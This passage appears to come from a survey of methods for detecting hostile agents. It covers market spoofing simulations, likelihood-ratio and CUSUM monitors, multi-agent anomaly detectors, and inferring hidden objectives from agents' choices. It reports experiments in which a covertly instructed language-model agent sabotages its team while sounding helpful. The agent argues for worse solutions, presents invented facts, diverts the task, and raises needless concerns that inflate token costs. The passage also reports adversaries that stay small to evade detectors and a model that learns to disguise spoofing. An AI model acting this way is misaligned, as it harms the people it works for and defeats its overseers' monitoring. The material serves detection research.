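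*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) uses a simulated market to measure the effects of spoofing. The market had either 28 or 65 ordinary traders, each with a private reason to hold or sell the asset and an imprecise estimate of its underlying value. Some ignored the order book. The others, the learners, used recent orders to estimate how likely a bid or offer at each price was to succeed, and chose the price with the best expected profit. The spoofer kept a buy order for 200 units just below the best bid. In the smaller market, buy orders normally totalled about 12 units.

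The large unfilled order made low bids seem hopeless to learning buyers and high prices seem achievable to learning sellers. In every version of the market that contained learners, prices rose after the spoofer arrived. Wang and Wellman ran each simulation with and without the spoofer, with everything else identical, so the spoof orders must have caused the difference.

Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) report who lost and who gained from this in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, an extended study of the same market. With 28 traders, the learners lost a combined 184 on average and the traders who ignored the book gained 19. With 65 traders, the learners lost 238 and the others gained 40. The losses were small compared with the total gains available from trading, about 18,400 in the smaller market and 43,500 in the larger one.

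The traders as a group seem to have lost many times what the spoofer gained. Wang and Wellman had the spoofer buy one unit when the price was below its long-run average and sell it later when the price was above. This plan earned 201.8 without spoofing and 206.1 with it in the smaller market, and 46.3 and 50.5 in the larger one. These runs used a shorter period of spoofing than the runs that measured the damage, so the gains and losses are not strictly comparable. The result fits Pechoucek's version of the adversarial test, which compares the harm with the actor's gain. It fits the original version less well because social welfare fell by only about 1 per cent or less.

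The small gain from spoofing also makes it harder to detect. In the smaller market, the spoofer would have made about 98 per cent of its profit anyway by buying low and selling high, so an investigator who looked only at its profits would see an ordinary, successful trader.

A spoofer's cancelled orders do not give it away, because honest traders constantly cancel orders when prices move. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which traders cancelled 95 per cent of limit orders on Nasdaq, and half of all orders lasted less than a second. The spoofer can say that it wanted to buy at that price and then changed its mind. Market makers have an even better excuse, since their business requires them to keep updating their offers. *The Agentic Regulator* describes an experiment in which a generative model that placed orders learned to spoof and to disguise the spoofing as legitimate market making.

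Guidance from the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2013), defines spoofing as making a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before it trades. The regulator does not count reckless trading as spoofing, or the cancellation of an order that was part of a genuine attempt to trade. Two traders could therefore place and cancel identical orders at the same times, with only one of them breaking the law.

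Victims can protect themselves by ignoring the order book, but then they lose useful information. Wang and Wellman let the traders choose new strategies once the spoofer was present. Fewer of them relied on the book, but in most versions of the market some still did, so spoofing continued to work. Wang and colleagues propose that exchanges hide the orders nearest to the current price, which would push the visible spoof orders further away and make them riskier to place. This would also take information away from honest traders. Fees for cancelling orders have a similar drawback, because market makers would pay them too.

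Spoofing was easier in these simulations than it would be in practice. The simulated spoofer could react instantly, so nobody ever managed to sell to its false orders. A real spoofer is slower and may have to buy what it only pretended to want.

### Defensible but inferior advice

Agents that work in teams give one another advice, which can be bad without being clearly wrong. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this with teams of language-model agents, programs that use a text-generating model to discuss and carry out tasks. Every agent in a team ran on GPT-4o-mini, but the researchers secretly instructed one to obstruct the work while sounding helpful and staying within its assigned role.

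They tried four kinds of obstruction. The table describes each one and gives the results on a set of programming problems, for teams whose members discussed each problem as equals and voted on the answer. The last column shows the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process and providers usually charge for.

| What the covert agent did | Innocent explanation | Problems solved | Tokens per problem |
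|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no covert agent) | – | 84% | 5,879 |
| Argued for a workable but worse solution | Caution, or a taste for simplicity | 74% | 6,086 |
| Presented invented facts as common knowledge | An honest mistake | 55% | 5,991 |
| Steered the team towards a different problem | A misreading, or an attempt to be useful | 51% | 6,187 |
| Raised needless concerns and asked for more checks | Thoroughness | 77% | 8,520 |

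Steering the team away from its assigned programming problem did the most damage here, because a good answer to the wrong problem still fails. In one example from Xie and colleagues, the other agents take up the new problem and build on it, so they end up doing most of the diverting themselves. In an example of invented facts, the covert agent recommends a software library that does not exist, the team adopts it without checking, and the finished program fails to run.

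The agent that argued for worse solutions did its greatest relative damage on multiple-choice questions. On a hard set of these, it reduced accuracy from 66 to 50 per cent in teams organised in layers, where one agent divided up the task, others solved the parts and another checked the result. Its advice was hard to refute because it appealed to real virtues. In one example, it urges the team to protect a program against every possible error, which leaves the program working but slow and difficult to maintain.

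Delay had little effect on the answers. The fall from 84 to 77 per cent may well be chance, since each figure rests on 100 problems, and on some other tasks the delayed teams scored slightly higher than the undisturbed ones. The harm was in token use, which rose by 68 per cent on a set of general-knowledge questions when the teams of equals included a delaying agent. Delay was also the hardest behaviour for Xie and colleagues' own detector to catch.

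Delay also has a selfish explanation. Xie and colleagues mention that a company selling a multi-agent service could plant an agent to use up tokens the customer pays for. A customer who sees a long discussion may be unable to tell from the transcript whether the agent is careful, its supplier is inflating the bill, or somebody wants the project to fail.

A team's structure affected how much harm one member could do. On the programming problems, the worst obstruction lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points in teams of equals, 16 in teams run by a coordinator and 14 in layered teams. Xie and colleagues suggest that misleading ideas spread more freely when nobody has the job of checking them. When the covert agent steered a team of equals towards a different problem, accuracy was 56 per cent with three agents and 31 per cent with six. However, every team in that comparison included the covert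 agent, so accuracy may have been lower in the larger teams because they coordinated worse.

These experiments measure how much damage an agent does when instructed to cause it, not how often agents behave this way unprompted. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and stronger teammates would probably notice more of the invented facts. But they might find it harder to object to the cautious adviser, because reasonable experts disagree about how much caution a task needs.

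### What the observer cannot check

All of these disguises depend on something about the agent that nobody else can verify. Dan relies on his private value for the item, the spoofer on what it believed and intended when it placed its orders, and the covert adviser on its judgement of which solution is best. To call the conduct hostile, an observer has to rule out every plausible value, belief or judgement that would have led an honest or merely selfish agent to do the same thing, and a single action seldom provides enough evidence to do so. Partners can make this even harder by dividing the harm between them, as when two poker players squeeze a third with bets that each look sensible alone.

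If an innocent explanation is true, the agent's later behaviour should fit it. If the item is really worth 95 to Dan, he should be glad to buy another one at 90. A trader who really wanted 200 units should not mind when somebody sells them to him. If Dan is pretending, he can keep up the pretence by buying at 90, but he loses 30 each time. This is therefore cheap in a single auction but becomes expensive if people keep offering him more items at that price.

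## Predicting normal behaviour and flagging deviations

A long record of an agent's conduct may reveal what a single action cannot. One way to use it is to learn how normal agents behave and then look for agents that behave differently. This takes four steps:

1. Learn from honest agents how likely each action is in each situation.
2. Compare what the suspect does with that prediction.
3. Add up the surprise over many actions.
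4. Flag the suspect when the total crosses a threshold.

### How many observations a test needs

Suppose normal traders cancel a certain kind of order half the time, while spoofers cancel it 90 per cent of the time. A spoofer is then 1.8 times as likely as a normal trader to cancel any given order (0.9/0.5), and 0.2 times as likely to leave it in place (0.1/0.5). Multiplying these figures over a trader's whole record gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the record fits a spoofer than a normal trader. Statisticians usually add the logarithms instead, so each cancellation adds ln 1.8, or 0.59, to the log-likelihood ratio, and each order left in place subtracts 1.61.

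The observer flags a trader whose likelihood ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the highest false alarm rate the observer will accept. If α is 1 per cent, the ratio must reach 100 (a logarithm of 4.61). Eight cancellations in a row are enough. A normal trader's ratio does not grow on average, because each order multiplies it by 1.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, and these average 1. Since the ratio also starts at 1 and never becomes negative, it has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100.

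A spoofer's log-likelihood ratio does grow, by an average of 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37, per order. This average is the divergence per action, D. In general,

D = Σ q(*a*) ln(q(*a*)/p(*a*)),

where p(*a*) and q(*a*) are the probabilities that a normal agent and an adversarial agent take action *a*. The test needs to accumulate ln(1/α) at a rate of D per observation, so it takes about ln(1/α)/D observations. For this spoofer, that is about 13 orders.

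A more cautious spoofer, who cancels 60 per cent of the time, has a D of only 0.02, so catching them takes about 229 orders. Catching one who cancels 51 per cent of the time takes about 23,000. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) proved a bound of this form in *Betting on Equilibrium* and checked it in a simulated soccer game. For small deviations, D grows roughly with the square of the deviation, so a player who deviates half as much takes about four times as long to catch. The detection times they measured followed this pattern.

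Reducing false alarms requires far fewer extra observations than catching cautious adversaries. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 per cent raises the number of orders needed to detect a spoofer only from 13 to 19. An observer who watches 100 traders and wants at most a 1 per cent chance of flagging any innocent one needs about 25 orders from a spoofer.

These figures are for an observer who knows how spoofers behave. A test designed for the 90 per cent spoofer would catch the 60 per cent spoofer less than a tenth of the time, however long it ran, because it treats every order left in place as strong evidence against spoofing. Gauthier and colleagues address this by averaging the likelihood ratios for many possible degrees of deviation. They tested the method in a simulated chase where the observer did not know how far a predator was deviating from its expected behaviour, and detection times still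 followed the same pattern.

A trader that turns hostile after 100 normal orders has, on average, a log-likelihood ratio of about −51 by then, so it could spoof about 150 more orders before the test flagged it. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure prevents this by resetting the ratio to zero whenever it becomes negative. However, CUSUM will eventually flag every normal trader if it runs for long enough, so its users choose an average time between false alarms instead of a false alarm rate.

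### Reputation scores

The simplest model of an agent's normal behaviour is a reputation score. A common formula is

(s + 1)/(s + f + 2),

where s is the number of deals the agent has honoured and f is the number it has broken. The score estimates the chance that the agent will honour its next deal. A newcomer starts at 1/2, and other agents might refuse to deal with anyone who scores below some threshold.

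Suppose an agent honours 98 deals worth 1 each, which brings its score to 0.99, and then cheats a partner out of 500. Its score falls only to 99/101, or about 0.98. An honest newcomer with three completed deals scores 0.8, so a threshold of 0.9 would exclude the newcomer and admit the cheat.

The formula fails here because it ignores the situation. It predicts the same honesty in a deal worth 500 as in a deal worth 1, although the agent has much more to gain from cheating in the larger one. Weighting each deal by its value would lower the cheat's score to 0.17, but only after the betrayal. Just before it, the weighted score is also 0.99. By the time the score drops, the cheat may no longer need its reputation, or may be able to return under a new name with a starting score of 1/2.

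A low score is also weak evidence of hostility. A purely selfish agent may build a good reputation on small deals to make a large betrayal possible. The scores also usually depend on reports from trading partners, who may be competitors with a reason to lie.

### Networks that predict teammates' actions

A better model predicts what an agent will do in each situation. In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023) built one for teams of agents that had learned by trial and error to earn a shared reward. After this training, the researchers gave each agent a separate recurrent neural network, which can take earlier events into account, for every teammate. During 20,000 practice games, each network learned to predict one teammate's next action from the agent's own observations.

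Kazari and colleagues did not assume that they knew how an adversary would behave, so they could not calculate a likelihood ratio. They instead scored each action as

ln(predicted probability of the action taken / predicted probability of the likeliest action).

Each action is scored as ln(p/p_max), where p is the probability the network gave that action and p_max is the highest probability it gave any action. The most likely action therefore scores 0. If the network gave the most likely action a 60 per cent chance and the action taken a 3 per cent chance, the score is ln 0.05, or −3.0. Dividing by p_max avoids penalising an agent when the network gave no action a high probability. The detector flags an agent when its average score falls below a threshold.

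The researchers then let an adversary control one member of the team. In one attack, the adversary chose whatever actions would most reduce the team's reward. In another, it fed that member false observations. The researchers measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked game looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

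| Task | AUC, harmful actions | AUC, false observations |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II battle, 5 units a side | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft II battle, 10 units a side | 1 | 0.999 |
| Tag, three hunters chasing one prey | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Foraging, five agents collecting four items | 0.979 | 0.873 |

In the larger battle, where games could last 150 steps, the detector caught both attacks in fewer than 10 steps on average, with almost no false alarms. Detection took a larger share of the game in Tag. The hunters' first few moves are almost random even in normal play, so an adversary's early moves don't stand out.

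Kazari and colleagues also trained an adversary that knew how the detector worked and lost reward for looking abnormal. In the battles and in Tag, it could escape detection only by behaving more like the agent it had replaced, so the team did better. In foraging, however, it did as much damage as an adversary that did not try to hide, and the detector caught only about 20 per cent of its attacks. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the foragers may see too little of one another's surroundings to predict one another well, or that the task may need such precise coordination that a small change can ruin it. The second explanation would be a problem for the whole approach, because the detector measures how unusual an action is, not how much harm it does.

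#### Later versions

The 2023 detector assumes a fixed list of possible actions, but a robot's motor commands can take any value in a range. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) adapts the method by having each network predict a bell curve over the teammate's possible actions. The further an action lies from the centre of the curve, relative to the curve's width, the lower its score. If the predictions are right, a normal agent's average score is the same in every situation, so the detector can use CUSUM to look for a change in that average.

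They tested it on four tasks. The table shows two of them: simulated robots that carry a load together, and a row of pistons that push a ball.

| Attack on one agent | Robots: team reward | Robots: AUC | Pistons: team reward | Pistons: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.7 | – | 228.6 | – |
| Most harmful actions | −107.6 | 0.996 | 83.1 | 0.999 |
| Random actions | −75.6 | 0.995 | 202.1 | 0.997 |
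| Small changes to normal actions | −42.7 | 0.674 | 215.1 | 0.581 |

Kazari and colleagues conclude that an attack can partly escape detection only if it has very little impact. The piston results support this, since small changes to one piston's actions reduced the team's reward by only 6 per cent. The robot results fit the conclusion less well, because small changes did almost a third as much damage as the worst attack, yet the detector did little better than guessing.

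The 2025 study also adapted the 2023 detector, by dividing each range of actions into steps, and compared it with the new one. Against the most harmful attack, the new detector had an AUC of at least 0.993 on all four tasks, while the old one's AUC ranged from 0.758 to 0.972. On two of the tasks, the old detector was better at detecting small changes.

*BARD-MARL* (2026) applies similar suspicion scores to traffic signals, with each agent controlling the lights at one junction. The detector flags the agents with the highest scores. In the controlled experiments, the number it flags depends on an assumed share of compromised agents. If that share is 10% but only 4 of 100 junctions are compromised, the detector will flag at least 6 uncompromised ones, even if they behave normally.

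### Finding an impostor in an improvised team

Members of an improvised team have never worked together, so they have no practice games to learn normal behaviour from. *It Is Among Us* (do Carmo Alves, Varma and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this situation that predicts how an impostor would act. An agent knows that exactly one of its teammates is trying to obstruct the team, and starts by giving each the same probability of being the impostor. Before each move, it simulates many possible futures, varying which teammate is the impostor, and estimates how much each available action would help the team. It then observes what its teammates actually do and raises the probability for those who chose unhelpful actions.

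In an example from the paper, an agent starts by giving each of its three teammates a one-third probability of being the impostor. Simulations give a move to the left a value of 0.891 and a move to the right a value of 0.321. The method takes the probability that an impostor would choose an action to be 1 minus that action's share of the total value, which is 0.265 for left and 0.735 for right. Two teammates go left and one goes right. The agent multiplies each teammate's one-third by the probability for its move, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The teammate that went right now has a 58 per cent probability of being the impostor, and the other two have 21 per cent each. The agent repeats this calculation after every move. An observer can use the same kind of updating to infer what an agent wants.

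Do Carmo Alves and colleagues tested the method in a grid world where agents collect boxes, some of which are too heavy for one agent. They compared it with three older methods. Two of these match each teammate to a set of known behaviour types, and the other tracks which tasks each teammate completes. The table gives the average probability assigned to the true impostor over 50 runs.

| Setting | Guessing | New method | Best older method |
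|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, two suspects | 50% | 76% | 53% |
| Larger grid, two suspects | 50% | 61% | 51% |
| Four suspects, boxes that one agent can carry | 25% | 35% | 27% |
| Four suspects, mostly boxes that need cooperation | 25% | 31% | 27% |

These figures are probabilities, not detection rates. With four suspects and heavy boxes, the method gave the innocent teammates a combined 69 per cent probability of being the impostor. The method was also given the teammates' types and abilities. When the agent had to estimate these as well, versions combining the new method with the older ones gave the true impostor a probability of 56 to 58 per cent with two suspects and 27 to 30 per cent with four. The method works poorly when honest agents and impostors often take the same actions. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, some teammate will look the most suspicious even if the team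 has no impostor.

According to do Carmo Alves and colleagues, the task-based method often misclassifies idle or less capable agents as adversaries because they rarely complete tasks. In these experiments, it instead failed to detect the impostor. The method updates its estimates only when an agent completes a task, and the impostor completed none, so its estimates for the impostor stayed at their initial values.

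### Baselines among self-interested agents

A detector's baseline is its model of normal behaviour. Kazari and colleagues could trust theirs because they recorded it before introducing any adversary. In a system that is already running, the record may include adversaries' behaviour. Suppose a quarter of the traders in the record are spoofers who cancel 90 per cent of their orders, and the rest are honest traders who cancel half of theirs. The average cancellation rate is then 60 per cent. Catching a spoofer takes about 20 orders with that average as the baseline, compared with 13 if the baseline is the honest traders' rate. Honest traders also deviate from the average, and a test for unusually few cancellations would flag them after about 226 orders.

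Updating the baseline as behaviour changes makes this worse, because the behaviour of any adversary the detector misses becomes part of the new baseline. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), which applies the same approach to the activations of language-model agents, updates its baseline gradually, partly to limit this contamination. But slow updating leaves the baseline out of date for longer when honest agents change their behaviour.

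Honest agents in a market have good reason to change their behaviour, since a profitable new strategy gets its value from others not having tried it. A detector that flags everything unusual will therefore flag honest agents too, while one that looks only for known kinds of attack leaves the system open to new ones. *SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) tested a likelihood-ratio detector on scripted clients of a web service, some of which were gathering information about the service. The detector caught every attack of the two types it was trained on, with no false alarms, but only 3 per cent of attacks of five new types.

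Honest self-interested agents also differ from one another. If half of them cancel 10 per cent of their orders and half cancel 90 per cent, the average is again 50 per cent, and a test against that average would quickly flag half of the honest traders. The observer could instead compare each agent with its own past behaviour or, for a language-model agent, with a personality profile. This would reveal an agent whose behaviour changed, but not one that had been hostile from the start.

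Most of the experiments avoid these difficulties by using cooperative teams, whose members share one goal and have usually stopped learning. In such a team, an agent that pursued its own interest at the team's expense would already be abnormal, so the detector does not have to distinguish selfishness from hostility. The high AUCs are therefore weak evidence of how well the same detectors would work in a market.

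Cooperative teams can also limit the damage without finding out who caused it. In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026), a team learns to cope with compromised members without ever identifying them. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) prepare a team for adversaries with many possible objectives. Both approaches depend on the other members working towards a common goal, which competitors in a market do not have.

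*Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) assumes self-interested players who receive private recommendations from a shared source, such as a navigation service that suggests routes. Normally, each player does best by following its recommendation as long as the others follow theirs. An adversary then alters the recommendations to harm one player, who can see only its own payoffs. That player knows how often each payoff should occur and uses a form of CUSUM to look for a change in those frequencies.

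In a small game where the player normally averaged 6.08 per round, the adversary had to reduce this by at least 0.5. With the detector set to give one false alarm every 50,000 rounds on average, the player noticed the attack after about 500 rounds and lost at most about 250 in total. The most harmful attack tested was the mildest one allowed, because it took much longer to detect. The detector also worked in a traffic simulation with 528 players. But the adversary in this study is an outsider who tampers with the recommendations, and the players behave as expected.

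An adversary who is one of the players can be much harder to detect. If the normal traders in a market are purely selfish, a rationally adversarial trader may act exactly as they would. D is then zero, and the adversary cannot be detected however long the record is. Tavakkoli and colleagues likewise state that, for their web service, no detector can do better than chance if adversarial and normal behaviour look identical to the observer.

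## Inferring an agent's hidden objective from its choices

A model of normal behaviour can show that an agent is unusual, but not what it wants. Other methods try to infer the agent's objective from its choices.

Planning starts from a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, proposed that people infer one another's goals by reversing this process. The observer lists the objectives the agent might have, gives each a prior probability, and works out how likely each objective would make each available action. After each action, the observer applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each objective's probability by the probability of that action under the objective, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Do Carmo Alves and colleagues used the same update in their search for an impostor.

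The observer also needs a model of how agents decide. A common model is the softmax rule, under which an agent takes action *a* with probability proportional to exp(β × U(*a*)). β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high β it almost never makes a mistake. At β = 1, an agent with two options picks the better one 73 per cent of the time if its utility is higher by 1, and 95 per cent of the time if its utility is higher by 3.

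### Recognising help and hindrance

*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) applied inverse planning to hostile goals. Twenty adults watched short animations of two agents in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The small agent wanted to reach one of these objects, but about 40 per cent of its moves failed. The large agent could push the small one and, in half of the 24 scenarios, could also move a boulder. Its possible goals were to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the small agent or hinder it. Participants saw each scenario cut off at four different points, for a total of 96 clips, and after each clip they chose which of the four goals the large agent had.

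The model gave a helping or hindering agent a reward of

ρ × (the small agent's expected reward) − (the cost of the large agent's own move),

where ρ is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. It works like the spite weight λ. The model started with equal probabilities for the four goals and updated them as the agents moved. In one scenario, the large agent first passes over both objects, so it might want either of them or be interested in the small agent. It then moves into the small agent's path and blocks it, which points to hindering.

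The model's probabilities correlated at 0.83 with the participants' judgements overall, 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. A rival model used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents, and reached 0.77 even though the researchers had fitted it directly to the participants' answers. Inverse planning also does not need a list of hindering behaviours. An agent can hinder another by pushing it, moving a boulder or standing still in a doorway, and the model can recognise all of these because they lower the other agent's expected reward.

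These correlations measure the model's agreement with the participants, not its accuracy, since both could have made the same mistakes. The task was also easier than finding an adversary in a market, because the hinderers did not try to hide what they were doing and gained nothing from hindering except the small agent's failure.

### When the harm also pays

An example with invented numbers shows how much the inference depends on the agent's own payoff. An agent repeatedly chooses between options A and B. Option A gives 10 to the agent and 10 to another party. Option B gives the other party 2. The observer considers two hypotheses: a selfish agent values only its own payoff, while a spiteful agent values its own payoff minus half of the other party's. The observer assumes that β = 1 and assigns a prior probability of 1 per cent to the spiteful hypothesis.

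Suppose B gives the agent 9. A selfish agent values A at 10 and B at 9, so it would choose B 27 per cent of the time. A spiteful agent values A at 10 − 5 = 5 and B at 9 − 1 = 8, so it would choose B 95 per cent of the time. Each choice of B therefore multiplies the odds of spite by 0.953/0.269, or 3.54. Five such choices multiply the odds by about 557, raising them from 1:99 to 5.6:1.

| B pays the agent | Selfish agent picks B | Spiteful agent picks B | Each choice multiplies the odds of spite by | Belief in spite after five choices of B |
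|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 27% | 95% | 3.54 | 85% |
| 10 | 50% | 98% | 1.96 | 23% |
| 12 | 88% | 99.8% | 1.13 | 2% |

The other party loses 8 in every row, but the observer draws very different conclusions. Harm is strong evidence of spite when it leaves the agent worse off, but it is almost no evidence of motive when the agent also benefits. To become as suspicious as in the first row, the observer would need to see 51 consecutive choices of B if B gave the agent 12, and about 960 if it gave the agent 15.

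The little evidence in the last row comes from mistakes. A selfish agent would choose A by mistake about 12 per cent of the time, and a spiteful one only about once in 400 choices. If neither ever made a mistake, both would always choose B and the observer would learn nothing.

Even the 85 per cent in the first row depends on the observer's list of hypotheses. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that the agent is selfish but has a private use for B, which raises B's value to the agent from 9 to 12. After five choices of B, the observer assigns 74 per cent to the private use and only 22 per cent to spite. An observer who had not thought of the private use would be fairly sure that the agent was spiteful.

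The result also depends on β. An ordinary selfish agent with β = 1 has a 0.14 per cent chance of choosing the option worth 9 five times in a row. If the agent is more careless than the observer assumes, with β = 0.1, the chance is 2.4 per cent. The observer would then wrongly suspect 17 times as many selfish agents.

### Recovering utilities from equilibrium play

In a game, an agent's best choice depends on what the others do, so all the agents' choices have to be interpreted together. Inverse game theory does this by assuming that the observed play is an equilibrium and looking for utilities that would make it one.

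Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, set up the problem as follows. The analyst knows the form of each player's utility function but not some of its parameters, θ, such as firms' costs or buyers' budgets. For any candidate θ, the analyst can calculate how much each player *i* would have gained by switching from its observed action *x_i* to its best alternative *y_i* while the others did what they did. Adding up these gains gives the players' total regret:

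Σ_i max over *y_i* of [u_i(*y_i*, the others' observed actions; θ) − u_i(the observed actions; θ)].

The total is zero exactly when the observed play is an equilibrium under θ, so the analyst searches for the θ that minimises the total. The form of the utility functions has to rule out trivial answers. If every payoff could be zero, for example, no agent could gain by switching, and any behaviour would count as an equilibrium.

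Goktas and colleagues generated 500 games of each of five kinds, computed how the players would behave, and checked how often their method recovered the parameters used to generate the games. In three of the kinds, buyers with fixed budgets shop for several goods. In the other two, firms compete by choosing quantities or prices.

| Game | Only budgets unknown | Budgets and tastes unknown |
|---|---|---|
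| Buyers who treat goods as substitutes | 100% | 12% |
| Buyers who need goods in fixed proportions | 36.8% | 1% |
| Buyers who spend a fixed share of their budget on each good | 100% | 99.6% |

For firms, the method recovered the true parameters in 95.2 per cent of the games in which they chose quantities and 78 per cent of those in which they chose prices. For buyers, it recovered the true budgets and tastes in only 12 per cent of games. The result for buyers is the most instructive for detection, because even the wrong estimates explained their behaviour well, with almost no regret implied.

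Goktas and colleagues also fitted a model of electricity sellers and consumers to hourly Spanish prices, and its forecasts had half the mean squared error of a standard statistical method. Forecasting success is weak evidence that an inferred motive is correct, because a false explanation can still be useful for forecasting.

Real records also contain errors. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) averaged the same total regret over many observations and tested how well this method handles such errors. They simulated 50 games in which 20 firms decided how much to sell in some of seven markets, then added random errors to the recorded quantities. An older method, which checks only whether a small change in quantity would have raised a firm's profit, predicted much less accurately once the errors exceeded about 5 per cent of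 the quantities. With noisy records, extra data made its predictions even worse. The new method's predictions deteriorated much more slowly. However, Feik and colleagues note that the estimated parameters can be wrong even when the predictions are perfect. The test also used random errors, whereas an adversary who tampered with its record would choose the errors that misled the analyst most.

#### Players who make mistakes

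Perfect players reveal which action they prefer but not by how much. If players follow the softmax rule, the frequencies of their actions also reveal the size of their preferences. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026), Liao, Zhu and colleagues use this to study zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. They assume that both players respond to each other by softmax, with a known η in the role of β. For any two actions *a* and *b*,

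ln(frequency of *a* / frequency of *b*) = η × (expected payoff of *a* − expected payoff of *b*).

With η = 0.5, for example, a player who chooses *a* twice as often as *b* expects a payoff about 1.4 higher from *a* than from *b*. If the players have *m* and *n* actions, their choice frequencies give *m* + *n* − 2 such equations. The analyst can recover a payoff table described by *d* unknown numbers only if *d* of these equations are independent.

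Liao and colleagues tested a case that fails this condition. Each player had six actions, which gave ten equations for six unknown numbers, but so many of the equations were redundant that they could not determine all six. Even with a million observations, the estimated payoffs did not converge to the true ones, although the predicted behaviour kept getting closer to the players' real behaviour. The payoff estimates also improved more slowly than the predicted behaviour in games with several stages. Increasing the number of recorded games from 10,000 to 100,000 cut the error in predicted behaviour by two-thirds, but the error in the payoffs by only about two-fifths.

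Spite is especially hard to detect in zero-sum games. The other player's payoff is always minus one's own, so a player with a spite weight of −0.5 values every gain 1.5 times as much as a selfish player does. Under the softmax rule, its choices are identical to those of a selfish player whose β is 1.5 times as high, so its spite can be mistaken for greater care.

### Why different objectives fit the same behaviour

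Outside zero-sum games, spite can be mistaken for something else. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their total output, and each has a unit cost of 30. Firm 1 has a spite weight of −0.5, and Firm 2 is selfish. In equilibrium, Firm 1 sells 30 units and Firm 2 sells 20.

An analyst who assumes that both firms care only about profit will conclude that Firm 1 makes its product for 20 a unit, because a selfish firm with that cost would also sell 30 units. This estimate fits the observation perfectly, and Firm 1 appears to have no regret. In fact, Firm 1 gave up 25 in profit, because it earned 600 by selling 30 units and would have earned 625 by selling 25. The method mistakes its spite for a low production cost. Adding spite to the utility function does not solve the problem by itself, because every combination of unit cost *c* and spite weight λ with *c* = 20 − 20λ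 fits this observation equally well.

More observations can help if the market changes between them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a deeper problem that observation cannot solve. They treat an agent as a combination of a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all its biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour. For any reward function whatever, some planner would produce that behaviour from it. Three explanations are always available:

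- The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and is good at getting what it wants.
- The agent wants the opposite, and always does what it wants least.
- The agent wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever its goals were.

An agent that harms everyone around it may intend the harm and be good at causing it, or it may intend to help but always choose the worst action for that goal. Observing it in more situations would not distinguish these cases, because the agent would behave identically in both.

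Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Each explanation in the list needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so it is close to the shortest possible. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases is likely to be longer. It also has a mirror image, with both the goals and the planner reversed, that is about equally simple. One could invent a programming language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but the argument probably holds for any reasonable language.

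"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that observers must make assumptions about which goals and mistakes are plausible, because behaviour alone cannot supply them. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. The softmax rule is one such assumption. Under it, agents make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, which rules out an agent that always chooses the worst option for its goal.

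In practice, ordinary incompetence is a more serious problem than cooperative agents that always make the worst choice, because adversaries can imitate ordinary mistakes. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, a covert agent presented invented facts to its team, but it could have been making honest mistakes. An observer that assumes agents are highly competent will mistake honest errors for hostility, while one that expects frequent errors will mistake sabotage for carelessness.

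Analysts also have to decide how the players take account of one another. *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) presents two methods for games with two players and two actions each. One assumes that a shared signal or expectation coordinates the players. The other assumes that each player responds, with some error, to what the other did last. Both were applied to simulated drivers who meet at a junction and either yield or proceed. Whether a driver who proceeds is aggressive or is following a convention depends partly on which assumption is right.

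### Changing the situation to separate hypotheses

An observer who can influence the situation can set up one in which the agent's choice reveals its objective. In the example of the two firms, suppose Firm 2 stops selling for a day. Firm 1 then has nobody to hurt, so it will sell 35 units if it is spiteful and has a unit cost of 30, or 40 units if it is selfish and has a unit cost of 20. That day's sales therefore distinguish between two explanations that fitted the earlier record equally well.

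The same idea works for the agent that repeatedly chose B at a payoff of 9. The observer thought there was a 22 per cent chance that the agent was spiteful and a 74 per cent chance that it had a private use for B. Suppose the observer now changes B so that it still pays the agent 9 but leaves the other party with 10, as A does. An agent with a private use for B will still choose it 88 per cent of the time, but a spiteful agent no longer has a reason to and will choose it only 27 per cent of the time. If the agent picks A once, the probability of spite rises to 58 per cent, and if it picks A again, to 79 per cent.

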